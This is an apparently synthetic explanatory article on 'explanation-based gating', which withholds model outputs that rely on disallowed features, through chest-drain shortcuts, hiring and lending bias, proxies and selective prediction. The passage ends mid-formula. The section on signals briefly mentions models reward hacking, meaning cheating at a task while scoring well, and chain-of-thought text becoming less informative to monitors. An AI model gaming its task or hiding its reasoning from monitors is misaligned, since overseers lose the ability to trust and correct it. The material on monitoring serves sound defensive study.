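# Blocking individual AI outputs when their explanations show reliance on disallowed features

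## What it means to gate an output on its explanation

Explanation-based gating is a method for withholding some outputs of a deployed machine learning model. For each output, a second procedure estimates what the output depends on, and blocks it if the law, a professional standard or the deployer's own policy forbids that basis. For example, a bank might want to block a credit refusal that depends on the applicant's sex, and a hospital might want to block a diagnosis that depends on a mark one of its scanners prints in the corner of every image. Such features are *disallowed*, and an output *relies* on a feature if changing the feature would change the output. An output that relies on a disallowed feature is *tainted*. Any other output is *sound*, though it can still be wrong. Older schemes withhold outputs when the model is uncertain, but a model can be highly confident in a tainted output.

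### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is usually easier to see on an X-ray than the edge of the collapsed lung, and most X-rays in hospital archives that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. A classifier trained on such an archive can therefore score well by detecting drains. The drain is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task.

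In an invented case, a surgeon puts a drain in a patient's chest to treat a collapsed lung. The lung re-expands, and the ward takes a follow-up X-ray with the drain still in place. The classifier returns "pneumothorax" with a confidence of 0.91. Before anyone sees the report, the gate makes a copy of the X-ray with the drain painted out and runs the classifier on it, which lowers the confidence to 0.34. The drop of 0.57 is the gate's score. It exceeds the hospital's threshold of 0.30, so the gate withholds the report and sends the X-ray to a radiologist. The radiologist finds the lung fully expanded, so nobody treats the patient for a collapse that has already resolved.

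If the lung had not re-expanded, the classifier could have produced the same two confidences, and the gate would have withheld a true report. This is the intended behavior, because the gate tests the basis of the report, which is equally bad in both cases. A patient with an untreated collapse and no drain is a harder case. The classifier returns "no pneumothorax", but would have returned "pneumothorax" if the film had shown a drain. By the definition above, this output also relies on the drain, specifically on its absence, and it is the most dangerous of these errors. A gate that runs only on films with a visible drain will never examine it.

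Real classifiers use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. They measured the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random film with the disease above a random film without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. The classifier was worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Jiménez-Sánchez,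 Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained new classifiers on a different collection and got 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

Such a gap does not prove reliance, since films with drains may differ from films without them in other ways. Edited images give stronger evidence. *RadEdit* (2023) took real films, erased the pneumothorax and kept the drain. A classifier trained on a collection in which only 1% of films showed a drain without a pneumothorax scored 93.3% on ordinary test films but 17.9% on the edited ones, wrongly detecting a collapsed lung in about four out of five edited films. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, scored 93.7% and 81.7%, so flaws in the editing cannot explain most of the first classifier's errors.

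The size of the problem depends on the model. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model pre-trained on medical images and reports together. They found only a small gap, 0.840 versus 0.812, but still saw signs of the shortcut in the model's inner layers. Three of the five films they checked by eye also contained a drain that an automatic labeller had missed, which is a reason for caution about the small gap.

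### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts: a model $f$, a score $s$ computed for each output, a threshold $\tau$, and an action $a$. For an input $x$ the system returns

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \\ a & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

where a higher $s(x)$ means stronger evidence that $f(x)$ relies on a disallowed feature. A score at or above the threshold is a *flag*. The action may be to block the output altogether, to defer the case to a person, or to show the output with a warning. A warning is the weakest of these, because the output still reaches the reader and the decision to disregard it is the reader's. Blocking makes little sense for the chest film, which somebody has to read in any event.

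Published systems come close to this design but don't quite match it. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, pair a predictor with an explainer and a "rejector", and withhold both the prediction and its explanation when the explanation's quality falls below a threshold. They define quality as being faithful to the model, stable, and plausible to the user. Only plausibility bears on disallowed features, because an explanation can be faithful and stable while showing that the prediction relied entirely on a disallowed feature such as the drain. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, withhold predictions that look discriminatory as well as predictions that are uncertain, and send them to human reviewers with the reasons attached. Their system can also reverse a prediction that is both suspect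 and uncertain. They set a minimum *coverage* in advance, the share of inputs for which the system must release an output, and this limits how much the gate can withhold, however many cases are suspect.

### One output or the model as a whole

A *per-instance explanation* describes what one particular output depends on, while a *global explanation* describes how the model behaves on average. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is a global finding, so it does not identify which reports relied on the drain. One film with a drain may show a collapse so large that the classifier would still report it with the drain painted out, and another may show only the drain.

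Lenders and colleagues' system uses both levels. It first looks for rules that hold across many predictions. In their worked example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with the same degree. Because the rule alone would make every prediction for that subgroup suspect, the system then checks each person the rule covers. It compares the decisions for the most similar people in a favoured group with those for the most similar people outside it.

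Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from audits, which test a model on a batch of cases before deployment or at intervals afterwards, usually with the correct answers available. For example, *UNMASK* (2026), a screening method for text classifiers, takes the texts in which a suspect cue appears but the true label contradicts it, and tests whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often there than when the cue is absent. A gate cannot run this test, because it works on a single case, without the correct answer, and only for as long as the user is willing to wait. However, it can act on that case, whereas an audit leads to a decision about the model, which is to retrain it so that it does not use the feature, restrict it, or keep it out of use.

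### Signals a gate can use

An *attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, and a gate could add up the scores of the pixels that show the drain. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) object in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that a person normally has to inspect such maps, and that several different maps can fit the same output.

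Their own method is a *counterfactual edit*, a small change to the input to see whether the output changes. An image generator adds or removes the drain, and the classifier runs again. The edit moved a classifier's confidence by 0.13 on average when every pneumothorax in the training data had come with a drain, and by 0.03 when half had. In the first classifier, removing a drain lowered the confidence by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22, which is consistent with the concern about patients who have no drain. Speed also matters for a gate. On small pictures of faces, the method took under three seconds per image, compared with more than forty for the method it builds on.

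With a language model, a gate can check the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, for a disallowed feature among the stated reasons. Lindsey (2026), writing for the AI developer Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this text may become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is scoring well by cheating at its task. A probe directly detects *presence*, meaning that the activations represent something. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), which sketches an auditing tool for hiring, points out that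 a model may detect an applicant's demographic group internally without that information affecting its recommendation. Presence can be very easy to establish. A separate drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with 97.1% accuracy overall. A gate that used this detector as its score would flag every film with a drain, whether or not the model's output relied on the drain.

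Finally, an *anomaly score* measures how far an input, or the model's processing of it, departs from what is normal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discusses the version that monitors the model's internal mechanisms. Anomaly scores don't require anyone to list the disallowed features beforehand, but they can flag cases that are unusual but allowed and miss disallowed features that the model routinely uses.

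### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

Imagine that a gate has processed 1,000 outputs, of which 100 were tainted.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of tainted outputs that the gate flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. The gate cuts the tainted share of what reaches the user from 10% to about 2.4%. But coverage falls to 83%, and more than half of the flags (90 of 170) are false alarms because sound outputs are much more common than tainted ones.

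Moving the threshold changes both rates together. AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. For a gate, it is the probability that a random tainted output gets a higher score than a random sound one. (For the chest classifier, the two groups were films with and without the disease, so the gate's AUROC can't be inferred from the classifier's.) But a deployed gate runs at one threshold, and the two rates at that threshold are its *operating point*. AUROC can be a poor guide to the operating point. For example, suppose one detector scores half of the tainted outputs above everything else and scores the remaining outputs at random. A second detector scores half of the sound outputs below everything else and scores the remaining outputs at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 50% of the tainted outputs and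 the second catches 2%.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which outputs relied on a disallowed feature. Even accurate labels for drains are not enough, because they record only whether a drain is present, not whether the output relied on it.

### The argument for gating

The case for installing a gate rests on four premises.

1. Whether an output relies on a disallowed feature is a definite fact about that output.
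2. A signal available at decision time tracks that fact.
3. At an affordable threshold, the gate catches enough tainted outputs to justify the sound ones it withholds.
4. What replaces a withheld output is better than the output.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail separately. Painting the drain out of a film requires filling the gap with something, and if two reasonable ways of filling it give different answers, it is unclear whether there is a single fact about reliance for the gate to find. Even if there is, the signal may miss it or respond merely to the presence of a drain. A signal that does track reliance may track it too loosely to justify the extra work. In the table above, a radiologist reads 170 films to catch 80 tainted reports, a workload that is practical only at some hospitals.

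The fourth premise is easy to overlook because "send it to a doctor" sounds like an answer. In the hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer et al., 2021), a film with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report. If a gate held back a correct alert for that long because it relied on a shortcut, the delay could harm the patient more than the shortcut would have. The person who takes over may also make mistakes, including the same ones the model makes.

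Stradiotti and colleagues support gating, arguing that a model should abstain when it cannot offer a satisfactory explanation. Lindsey also makes the case, and considers monitors on internal activations increasingly urgent. Weng and colleagues give grounds for doubt in their objections to attribution maps, as does *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025), which tests whether explanations produced after the fact merely rationalise the output they are supposed to explain.

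## When an output relies on a disallowed feature

The first premise of the argument for gating is that reliance is a definite fact about each output. This is true in the simplest case, such as a credit model that takes the applicant's sex as an input. A lender can run the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the answers. Few disallowed features are so easy to isolate. A résumé can show an applicant's sex through a first name, a pronoun or membership of a women's football team, and a postcode can reveal race even if race is not an input.

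### Presence and reliance

Reading a résumé is enough to tell whether it mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether a screening model's score depends on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish a feature's presence from a model's reliance on it, before turning to its main subject, how to train models not to use unwanted features. A person or another model can establish presence by inspecting a text or a set of activations. Establishing reliance requires running the model on a changed input or tracing its computation, because reliance is a property of how the model maps inputs to outputs.

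A model can represent a trait without using it, and it can also use a feature that does not appear in its output. A language model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognizing the harm, but the refusal contains nothing harmful, so a search of the output would miss the reason for the refusal. Checking only features present in the input can also miss what the model used. In the case of the patient with an untreated collapsed lung and no chest drain, the mistaken report relied on the drain's absence.

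### Changing only the feature

Write an input as $(a, r)$, where $a$ is the value of the feature in question and $r$ is everything else. The output $f(a, r)$ relies on the feature if there is some other value $a'$ for which

$$f(a', r) \neq f(a, r).$$

This is a statement about one output, because $r$ stays fixed at its values for that case. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a weaker property of the model as a whole: an input is influential if changing it alone would change the output for at least one possible applicant. Suppose that a lender's model considers sex only for applicants under 25. Sex is influential in that model, but the refusal of a 40-year-old does not rely on it. The model should therefore fail an audit, but a gate should still release that refusal.

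Reliance also comes in degrees. For a model that produces a score $s$, the obvious measure is the size of the change, $|s(a, r) - s(a', r)|$, which was 0.57 for the film with the drain painted out. For a yes-or-no output, Datta and colleagues measure the probability that the output changes when the feature takes the value it has for a randomly chosen member of the population. They average over all applicants, but a gate could fix one applicant and average only over the replacement values.

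The hard part of testing for reliance is changing only the disallowed feature. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymized résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They asked five language models, all from older generations, to estimate a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

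The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. In one pair, the woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the man was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore varied the two kinds of cue separately in a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models. With the wording held constant, the man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role. The male-coded wording raised it in all eight. How far these estimates rely on gender therefore depends on whether "technical lead" is part of how a man presents himself or part of what he does at work, which running the models again cannot settle.

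An edit can test for reliance on gender only if it leaves the rest of the résumé intact, and even changing a name doesn't meet that condition. Keita and colleagues point out that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and "Mrs." indicates that the applicant is married. A gate that turns "Mrs. Emily Walker" into "Mr. Ryan Allen" therefore changes several things at once, and a different score shows only that at least one of them mattered. Fel and colleagues attach the same condition to their own measures of reliance.

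### Two reasons that are each sufficient

Suppose one lender's model approves a loan if the applicant is married or has a guarantor, while a second model requires both. In US lending, marital status is a disallowed feature and having a guarantor is a permitted one.

| Married | Guarantor | "Or" model | "And" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | Approve | Refuse |
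| No | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

Both models approve a married applicant with a guarantor. In the "or" model, either feature is enough for approval, so removing only one changes nothing. Testing the features one at a time therefore shows no reliance on either, although the approval depends on the two together. In the "and" model, removing either feature turns the approval into a refusal, so the output relies on both.

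*Shapley values*, an idea from game theory that many attribution methods borrow, give a different answer. The calculation starts with no features present, adds them one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. In the "or" model, marriage contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the guarantor, so its Shapley value is

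$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The guarantor also gets one half. In the "and" model, marriage contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each feature gets one half again. Shapley values therefore divide the credit for an output identically in two models that treat unmarried people very differently.

For a gate, the removal test gives the more useful verdict here. The "or" model would also have approved an unmarried applicant with the same guarantor, so nobody has grounds to complain about this approval. The model's unlawful rule harms unmarried applicants who have no guarantor. The model refuses them but would approve them if they were married, so the removal test catches those refusals. Some legal standards are stricter. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable if sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even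 if the employer would have made the same decision for another reason. A gate that enforced this standard could not use the removal test alone.

The removal test fails when two features carry the same disallowed trait. Suppose a screening model marks a candidate down if the résumé has a woman's first name or the pronouns "she/her". If a woman's résumé has both, changing only one makes no difference. A gate that edits one cue at a time will therefore release an output that depends on her sex. The gate has to change all the cues together, so someone must first list them. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten cues have 1,023.

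### What to put in the feature's place

To test whether an output relies on a feature, a gate has to put something in the feature's place, even if only a blank, and that choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model invites candidates to interview if they score at least 0.55. It scores one résumé 0.58 with male pronouns, 0.58 with no pronouns and 0.52 with female pronouns, because it treats a missing pronoun as male. If the candidate is a woman, she is rejected, and either deleting her pronouns or swapping them for male ones would get her an interview. If the candidate is a man, he is invited. Deleting his pronouns doesn't change that, so the invitation doesn't appear to rely on them, but swapping them for female ones gets him rejected, which suggests that it does.

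Fel and colleagues include both kinds of replacement among their measures. One deletes the part of the model's internal representation that encodes gender, and another replaces it with the value from a different applicant. They prove that if the score is a weighted sum of the internal features, and the inputs vary in the unwanted feature, all their measures are zero exactly when the weight on that feature is zero. This result holds for the model as a whole but does not carry over to each output. Deletion changes the score by the weight times the amount of the feature in that input. With a weight of 0.5 and an amount of zero, deletion changes nothing, while swapping in another applicant's value of 1 raises the score by 0.5.

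The purpose of the rule often determines which replacement to use. A ban on sex discrimination concerns whether a man would have been treated as this woman was, so she should be compared with a man, not with an applicant whose résumé has no pronouns. In the chest-drain case, the hospital wants to know what the classifier would have reported for the same patient without a drain. Covering the drain with a grey rectangle does not show this, because no real film contains one and the classifier may react to the rectangle itself. Filling the area with realistic lung tissue is better. But if the drain lies over the edge of the collapsed lung, the film does not record what is underneath. The classifier may report a pneumothorax when a realistic filling continues the edge but not when it omits the edge, in which case the edit gives no definite verdict for that film.

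### Scores, decisions and chance

A feature can affect a score without affecting the decision. Suppose being a man adds 0.06 to a credit score, and the lender approves applications at 0.50 or above. A man who scores 0.81 would have scored 0.75 as a woman and still got the loan. A man who scores 0.52 would have scored 0.46 as a woman and been refused. Sex raises both men's scores by the same amount, but only the second approval relies on it.

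Whether the first man's approval is sound depends on how else the lender uses the score. If the score also sets the interest rate, he is paying less than an equally creditworthy woman would. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so the rate counts as well as the approval. A gate must therefore test every output that has consequences, and bias can favor different groups in different outputs. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models of the GPT-4 generation identical résumés with different names or pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired, but most of the models offered women less pay. A check on the hiring decision alone would have missed the difference in pay.

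Language models add a further difficulty because they generate text partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose that a model recommends a candidate with probability 0.7 when the résumé has a man's name and 0.6 when it has a woman's. If it recommends a man, these probabilities don't determine whether it would have recommended him under a woman's name. That depends on how the random draws in the two runs are paired, and no fact about the model makes one pairing the right one. If the draws match as closely as possible, the name made the difference in about 14% of the recommendations (0.1 out of 0.7). If the draws are independent, the figure is 40%, and other pairings raise it to as much as 57%.

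The gap of 0.1 between the two probabilities is definite, though, and a gate can estimate it by running each version several hundred times. The estimate shows the deployer how the model treats this candidate in general, but not whether this particular recommendation depended on the name.

### What makes a feature disallowed

The definition of reliance applies to any feature, disallowed or not. A feature may be disallowed because of the law, the purpose of the task or the deployer's own policy, and what counts as the feature differs among the three.

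The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act explicitly lists the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance, and the exercise of certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which interprets the act, revised its rules in April 2026. According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit-scoring system may use only age from this list as a variable, and may not count it against elderly applicants. If a gate detects that a score relied on any of the others, the score violates the rules.

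The rules treat neutral criteria such as postcodes differently. Under the old rules, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate business justification, a doctrine known as *disparate impact*. The new rules drop this doctrine. A neutral criterion now breaks the rules only if it functions as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected trait. No test on one application and one score can detect that intention.

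The change may not last. It took effect on July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether the courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the act. In October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to stop it, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB also acknowledges that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court recognized them in 2015. Federal rules on a bank's use of postcodes can therefore differ between its mortgages and its car loans.

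European Union law takes the broader approach. Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, forbids treating a person less favourably because of sex. It also forbids an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither rule requires proof of intent. But to apply the second, a court compares groups and weighs the justification, so it rules on the criterion rather than on a single refusal.

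Neither system accepts accuracy as a general excuse for using the trait itself. The EU directive originally let insurers charge men and women different premiums where actuarial evidence supported it, and the Court of Justice struck that exception down in 2011. In medicine, by contrast, accuracy is nearly all that matters, and a feature is usually disallowed because it misleads. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines this formally by dividing an input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part lacks during training, but adds no such information in deployment.

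One test of this used models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Some of these algorithms use only the ranking of the numbers they encounter, so stretching the numbers without changing their ranking provably cannot affect which of them does better. It should not affect the prediction either. Yet after the numbers were stretched, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23, which shows that the model had been relying on their size.

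A similar check helps to sort medical features. Editing a chest drain out of an X-ray does not change the state of the lung, so it should not change the report. But changing a patient's sex can change the right answer. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, who clear it more slowly than men. A dosing model that ignored sex would be less accurate, and a gate that blocked every output relying on sex would block the correct doses.

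A hospital might also object to features that the formal definition does not cover. If new films resemble those in the archive, a chest drain will still predict pneumothorax after deployment, so it may not be spurious by Tanaka and colleagues' definition. The hospital still has reason to disallow it, because the alert is meant to find untreated patients, and patients with drains have already been treated. That judgment depends on the model's purpose, which cannot be inferred from statistics on the archive.

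Company policy can disallow features that neither law nor clinical practice rules out. An employer might forbid a screening model to use the name of an applicant's university, though no law requires this. Policy is useful for a gate because the deployer can define the feature as precisely as the test requires.

Sex may thus be used to set a dose of zolpidem but not a credit score. The rule can also vary within a single kind of decision. US law allows *special purpose credit programs*, which offer loans to groups that would otherwise go without. Under the new rules, a for-profit lender may no longer use sex to decide who is eligible for such a program, but a nonprofit lender still may if the program is for its own members or for an economically disadvantaged group. A list of disallowed features must therefore be specific to a decision and a decision-maker. A general-purpose language model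 may get questions about both dosing and lending, so the gate must first identify which decision is being made.

### Four banks and a postcode

A *proxy* is a permitted feature that carries information about a disallowed one. Postcodes are the standard example. Datta and colleagues describe four banks that serve a city with two white areas, W1 and W2, and two Black areas, B1 and B2. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 100 people apply from each area, that everyone in an area is of the same race, and that half the applicants in each area are keen to borrow and half are lukewarm.

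| Bank | Whom it approves | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | White applicants | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Inferred | Applicants from W1 and W2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Unrelated | Applicants from W1 and B1 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Masked | Keen applicants from W1 and W2, lukewarm ones from B1 and B2 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The Explicit and Inferred banks make the same decision about every applicant, though only the Explicit bank takes race as an input. The Unrelated and Masked banks have the same approval rates, and comparing those rates across racial groups would not reveal a problem at either bank. But the Masked bank rejects every Black applicant who really wants a loan and makes its offers to the Black applicants least likely to accept.

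A gate that tests for reliance on the postcode cannot distinguish these cases, because moving an applicant from B2 to W1 turns a refusal into an approval at both the Inferred bank and the Unrelated bank. At the Unrelated bank, the areas that qualify have nothing to do with race.

Datta and colleagues solve this by looking inside the program. They define a model as having *proxy use* of race if some intermediate step in its computation is strongly associated with race and also affects the output. The Masked bank's program must at some point separate W1 and W2 from B1 and B2. That step predicts race perfectly, and changing its result changes who gets a loan, so the program has proxy use. The Unrelated bank's program can check whether the area is W1 or B1, which reveals nothing about race.

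They measure the association between a step's result $X$ and the protected trait $Z$ by

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. In this city, "Is the area W1 or W2?" scores 1, and "Is the area W1 or B1?" scores 0. The area itself scores 0.5, because it determines the applicant's race, but race does not determine which of two areas the applicant lives in. Measuring in both directions is deliberate. Given enough inputs, a model could predict almost any protected trait from them, so a rule against every set of features that predicts race would rule out most machine-learned models.

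Real neighbourhoods are mixed, and the measure falls quickly as mixing increases. If one resident in five belonged to the other group, the question "Is the area W1 or W2?" would still identify an applicant's race correctly 80% of the time, but its score would drop from 1 to 0.16. The deployer has to choose the threshold at which an association is too strong, because the mathematics does not determine it.

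### When reliance on a proxy counts

On the strictest view, relying on any feature associated with a protected trait is the same as relying on the trait. The argument for it is that applicants at the Inferred bank get exactly the same decisions as they would at the Explicit one, even though the model uses an address. The objection is that almost everything about a person is associated with sex, race or age, including income, which a lender can hardly ignore. The strict view would also wrongly count the Unrelated bank as relying on race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) defines a proxy by its association with the trait, but generally calls its use discrimination only if the proxy has a causal role in the decision. Even that combination is too broad for a gate, because the postcode predicts race at the Unrelated bank and also determines its decisions.

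The opposite view is that only reliance on the trait itself counts, not reliance on a proxy. This rule is easy to state and test, and the CFPB's new text comes close to it, but with an exception for intentional proxies. The objection is that the rule makes the ban easy to evade. The Explicit bank could delete race from its inputs, switch to postcodes and go on refusing the same people. A model trained on past lending decisions could also end up refusing them without anyone intending it.

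A middle view counts a proxy only when the protected trait influences it. One version is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires a causal model, a diagram with equations that describe how the trait affects a person's other features. To test a decision, one infers the background facts about the applicant, switches the trait, recalculates everything the trait affects, and runs the predictor again. If race influences where people live, switching an applicant's race may also change the postcode, and a decision that depended on the postcode may change with it. Features the trait does not influence stay the same, so the predictor may use them. The definition suits a gate because it applies to individuals.

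The main objection is that the verdict depends on the causal model, and the data rarely show which model is right. Suppose that 80% of a city's white residents and 20% of its Black residents live in the north, and that a lender approves only applicants from the north. It refuses a Black applicant from the south. In one causal model, race affects where people can live, for example because landlords discriminated. At least 75% of Black residents of the south would then have lived in the north had they been white, so the refusal probably depended on race. In another model, the time and place of a family's arrival explain both its racial classification and its address, and race itself has no effect. Changing the applicant's race would then leave the address unchanged, so the refusal did not depend on race. Both models fit the 80% and 20% figures exactly. Even the first model gives only a lower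 bound of 75%, because the data don't identify which residents of the south would have lived elsewhere.

It is also unclear what switching a person's race or sex would mean. A woman might have had different schooling, friends and ambitions if she had been raised as a boy, and a causal model has to specify which of these count as effects of sex and which belong to the person. The problem is small when only a pronoun changes, but it is hard to see what evidence would settle the question when much of the person's life would change too.

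Proxy use, as Datta and colleagues define it, is another version of the middle view, and it avoids causal models of society. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on how the program is written. The Unrelated bank could rewrite its rule so that the program first checks whether the area is white. If so, it approves applicants from W1, and if not, it approves applicants from B1. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the program now has proxy use because it contains a step that predicts race perfectly and affects the result.

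Datta and colleagues accept this dependence because they proved that the alternative is worse. They listed four conditions that any reasonable definition should meet:

- Using the trait directly counts as proxy use.
- Replacing the trait with a perfect predictor of it does not stop the use from counting.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are statistically independent of the trait does not have proxy use.

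No definition that considers only the relation between inputs and outputs can meet all four requirements, so the method also examines the model's code. It therefore needs full access to the model, which a deployer who rents one from a vendor does not have. The implementation covers decision trees, regressions and similar models, whose steps can be listed and tested. A large neural network has far more intermediate steps, and information about race may be spread across many of them.

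After the method finds proxy use, someone must still decide whether to tolerate it. Datta and colleagues leave this to a *normative judgment oracle*, a person or body with the authority to rule on each case. Business necessity can excuse some proxies. Under US law, voluntary attributes such as hairstyle have also not counted as proxies for race, however strong the correlation. The gate cannot make this judgment, so it would have to apply rulings that people had already made.

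### Which features allow a definite verdict

The premise holds best for a feature that has its own input field, such as sex or marital status in a credit application. There are few alternative values to try, the rest of the application stays the same, and the model always gives the same answer for the same input. The lender does not need to know the applicant's sex, because an output that changes with the value entered relies on sex, whichever value is true. This matters in the United States, where the CFPB's rules restrict the personal information a lender may collect and use outside a self-test.

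Physical marks in an image, such as chest drains and hospital stamps, come next. The verdict is definite when every realistic way of filling in the marked area leads to the same decision, which a gate can check by trying several. A stamp in an empty corner of the film will usually pass this check, but a drain lying across the edge of the lung may not.

When a trait runs through a whole text, as gender runs through a résumé, whether an output relies on it has a definite answer only for a specified set of cues. A gate can establish that the score changes when the name, title and pronouns change together, at least for a model that does not answer at random. Saying that the score relies on gender adds a claim about which cues make up gender, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A deployer that wants to use a gate here should write down the cues in advance.

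The premise mostly fails for proxies. Whether a refusal relied on race through a postcode depends on a causal model of the city, how somebody wrote the program, or what the lender intended, and none of these is a fact about the single refusal. A deployer can restore a definite verdict by disallowing the postcode itself as a matter of policy. The gate can then change the postcode and check whether the decision changes. This would catch every tainted refusal at the Inferred bank, but it would also block every decision at the Unrelated bank, which did nothing wrong.

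## Abstaining for uncertainty and abstaining for bad reasons

Withholding outputs that were reached for bad reasons is a recent variation on *selective prediction*, in which a model abstains on some inputs to make fewer errors on the rest. Selective prediction has a rule for when to abstain, measures of the benefits and drawbacks of abstaining, and a standard way to set the threshold. A gate that checks reasons can use all three, but it needs a different score.

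### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $a$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer to a particular input is correct. Releasing the answer then costs $1 - p$ on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

$$1 - p > a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 1 - a.$$

If a wrong report costs a hospital ten times as much as having a radiologist read the film, $a$ is 0.1, and the hospital should release only reports with at least a 90% chance of being correct. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining cannot lower the expected cost once $a$ reaches 0.5.

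Both $a$ and $p$ are hard to obtain. In their survey of abstention methods, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out that the right value of $a$ depends heavily on the context. That value should also account for the mistakes of whoever takes over the case. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so practical systems use the model's own confidence instead. The same comparison of costs applies to a gate on reasons, but it also needs the gate's detection and false-positive rates.

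### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Many deployers cannot put a price on an abstention but do know how many cases their staff can handle. For them the useful quantities are coverage and *selective risk*, the error rate among the outputs that the system releases. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system releases its output on $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then

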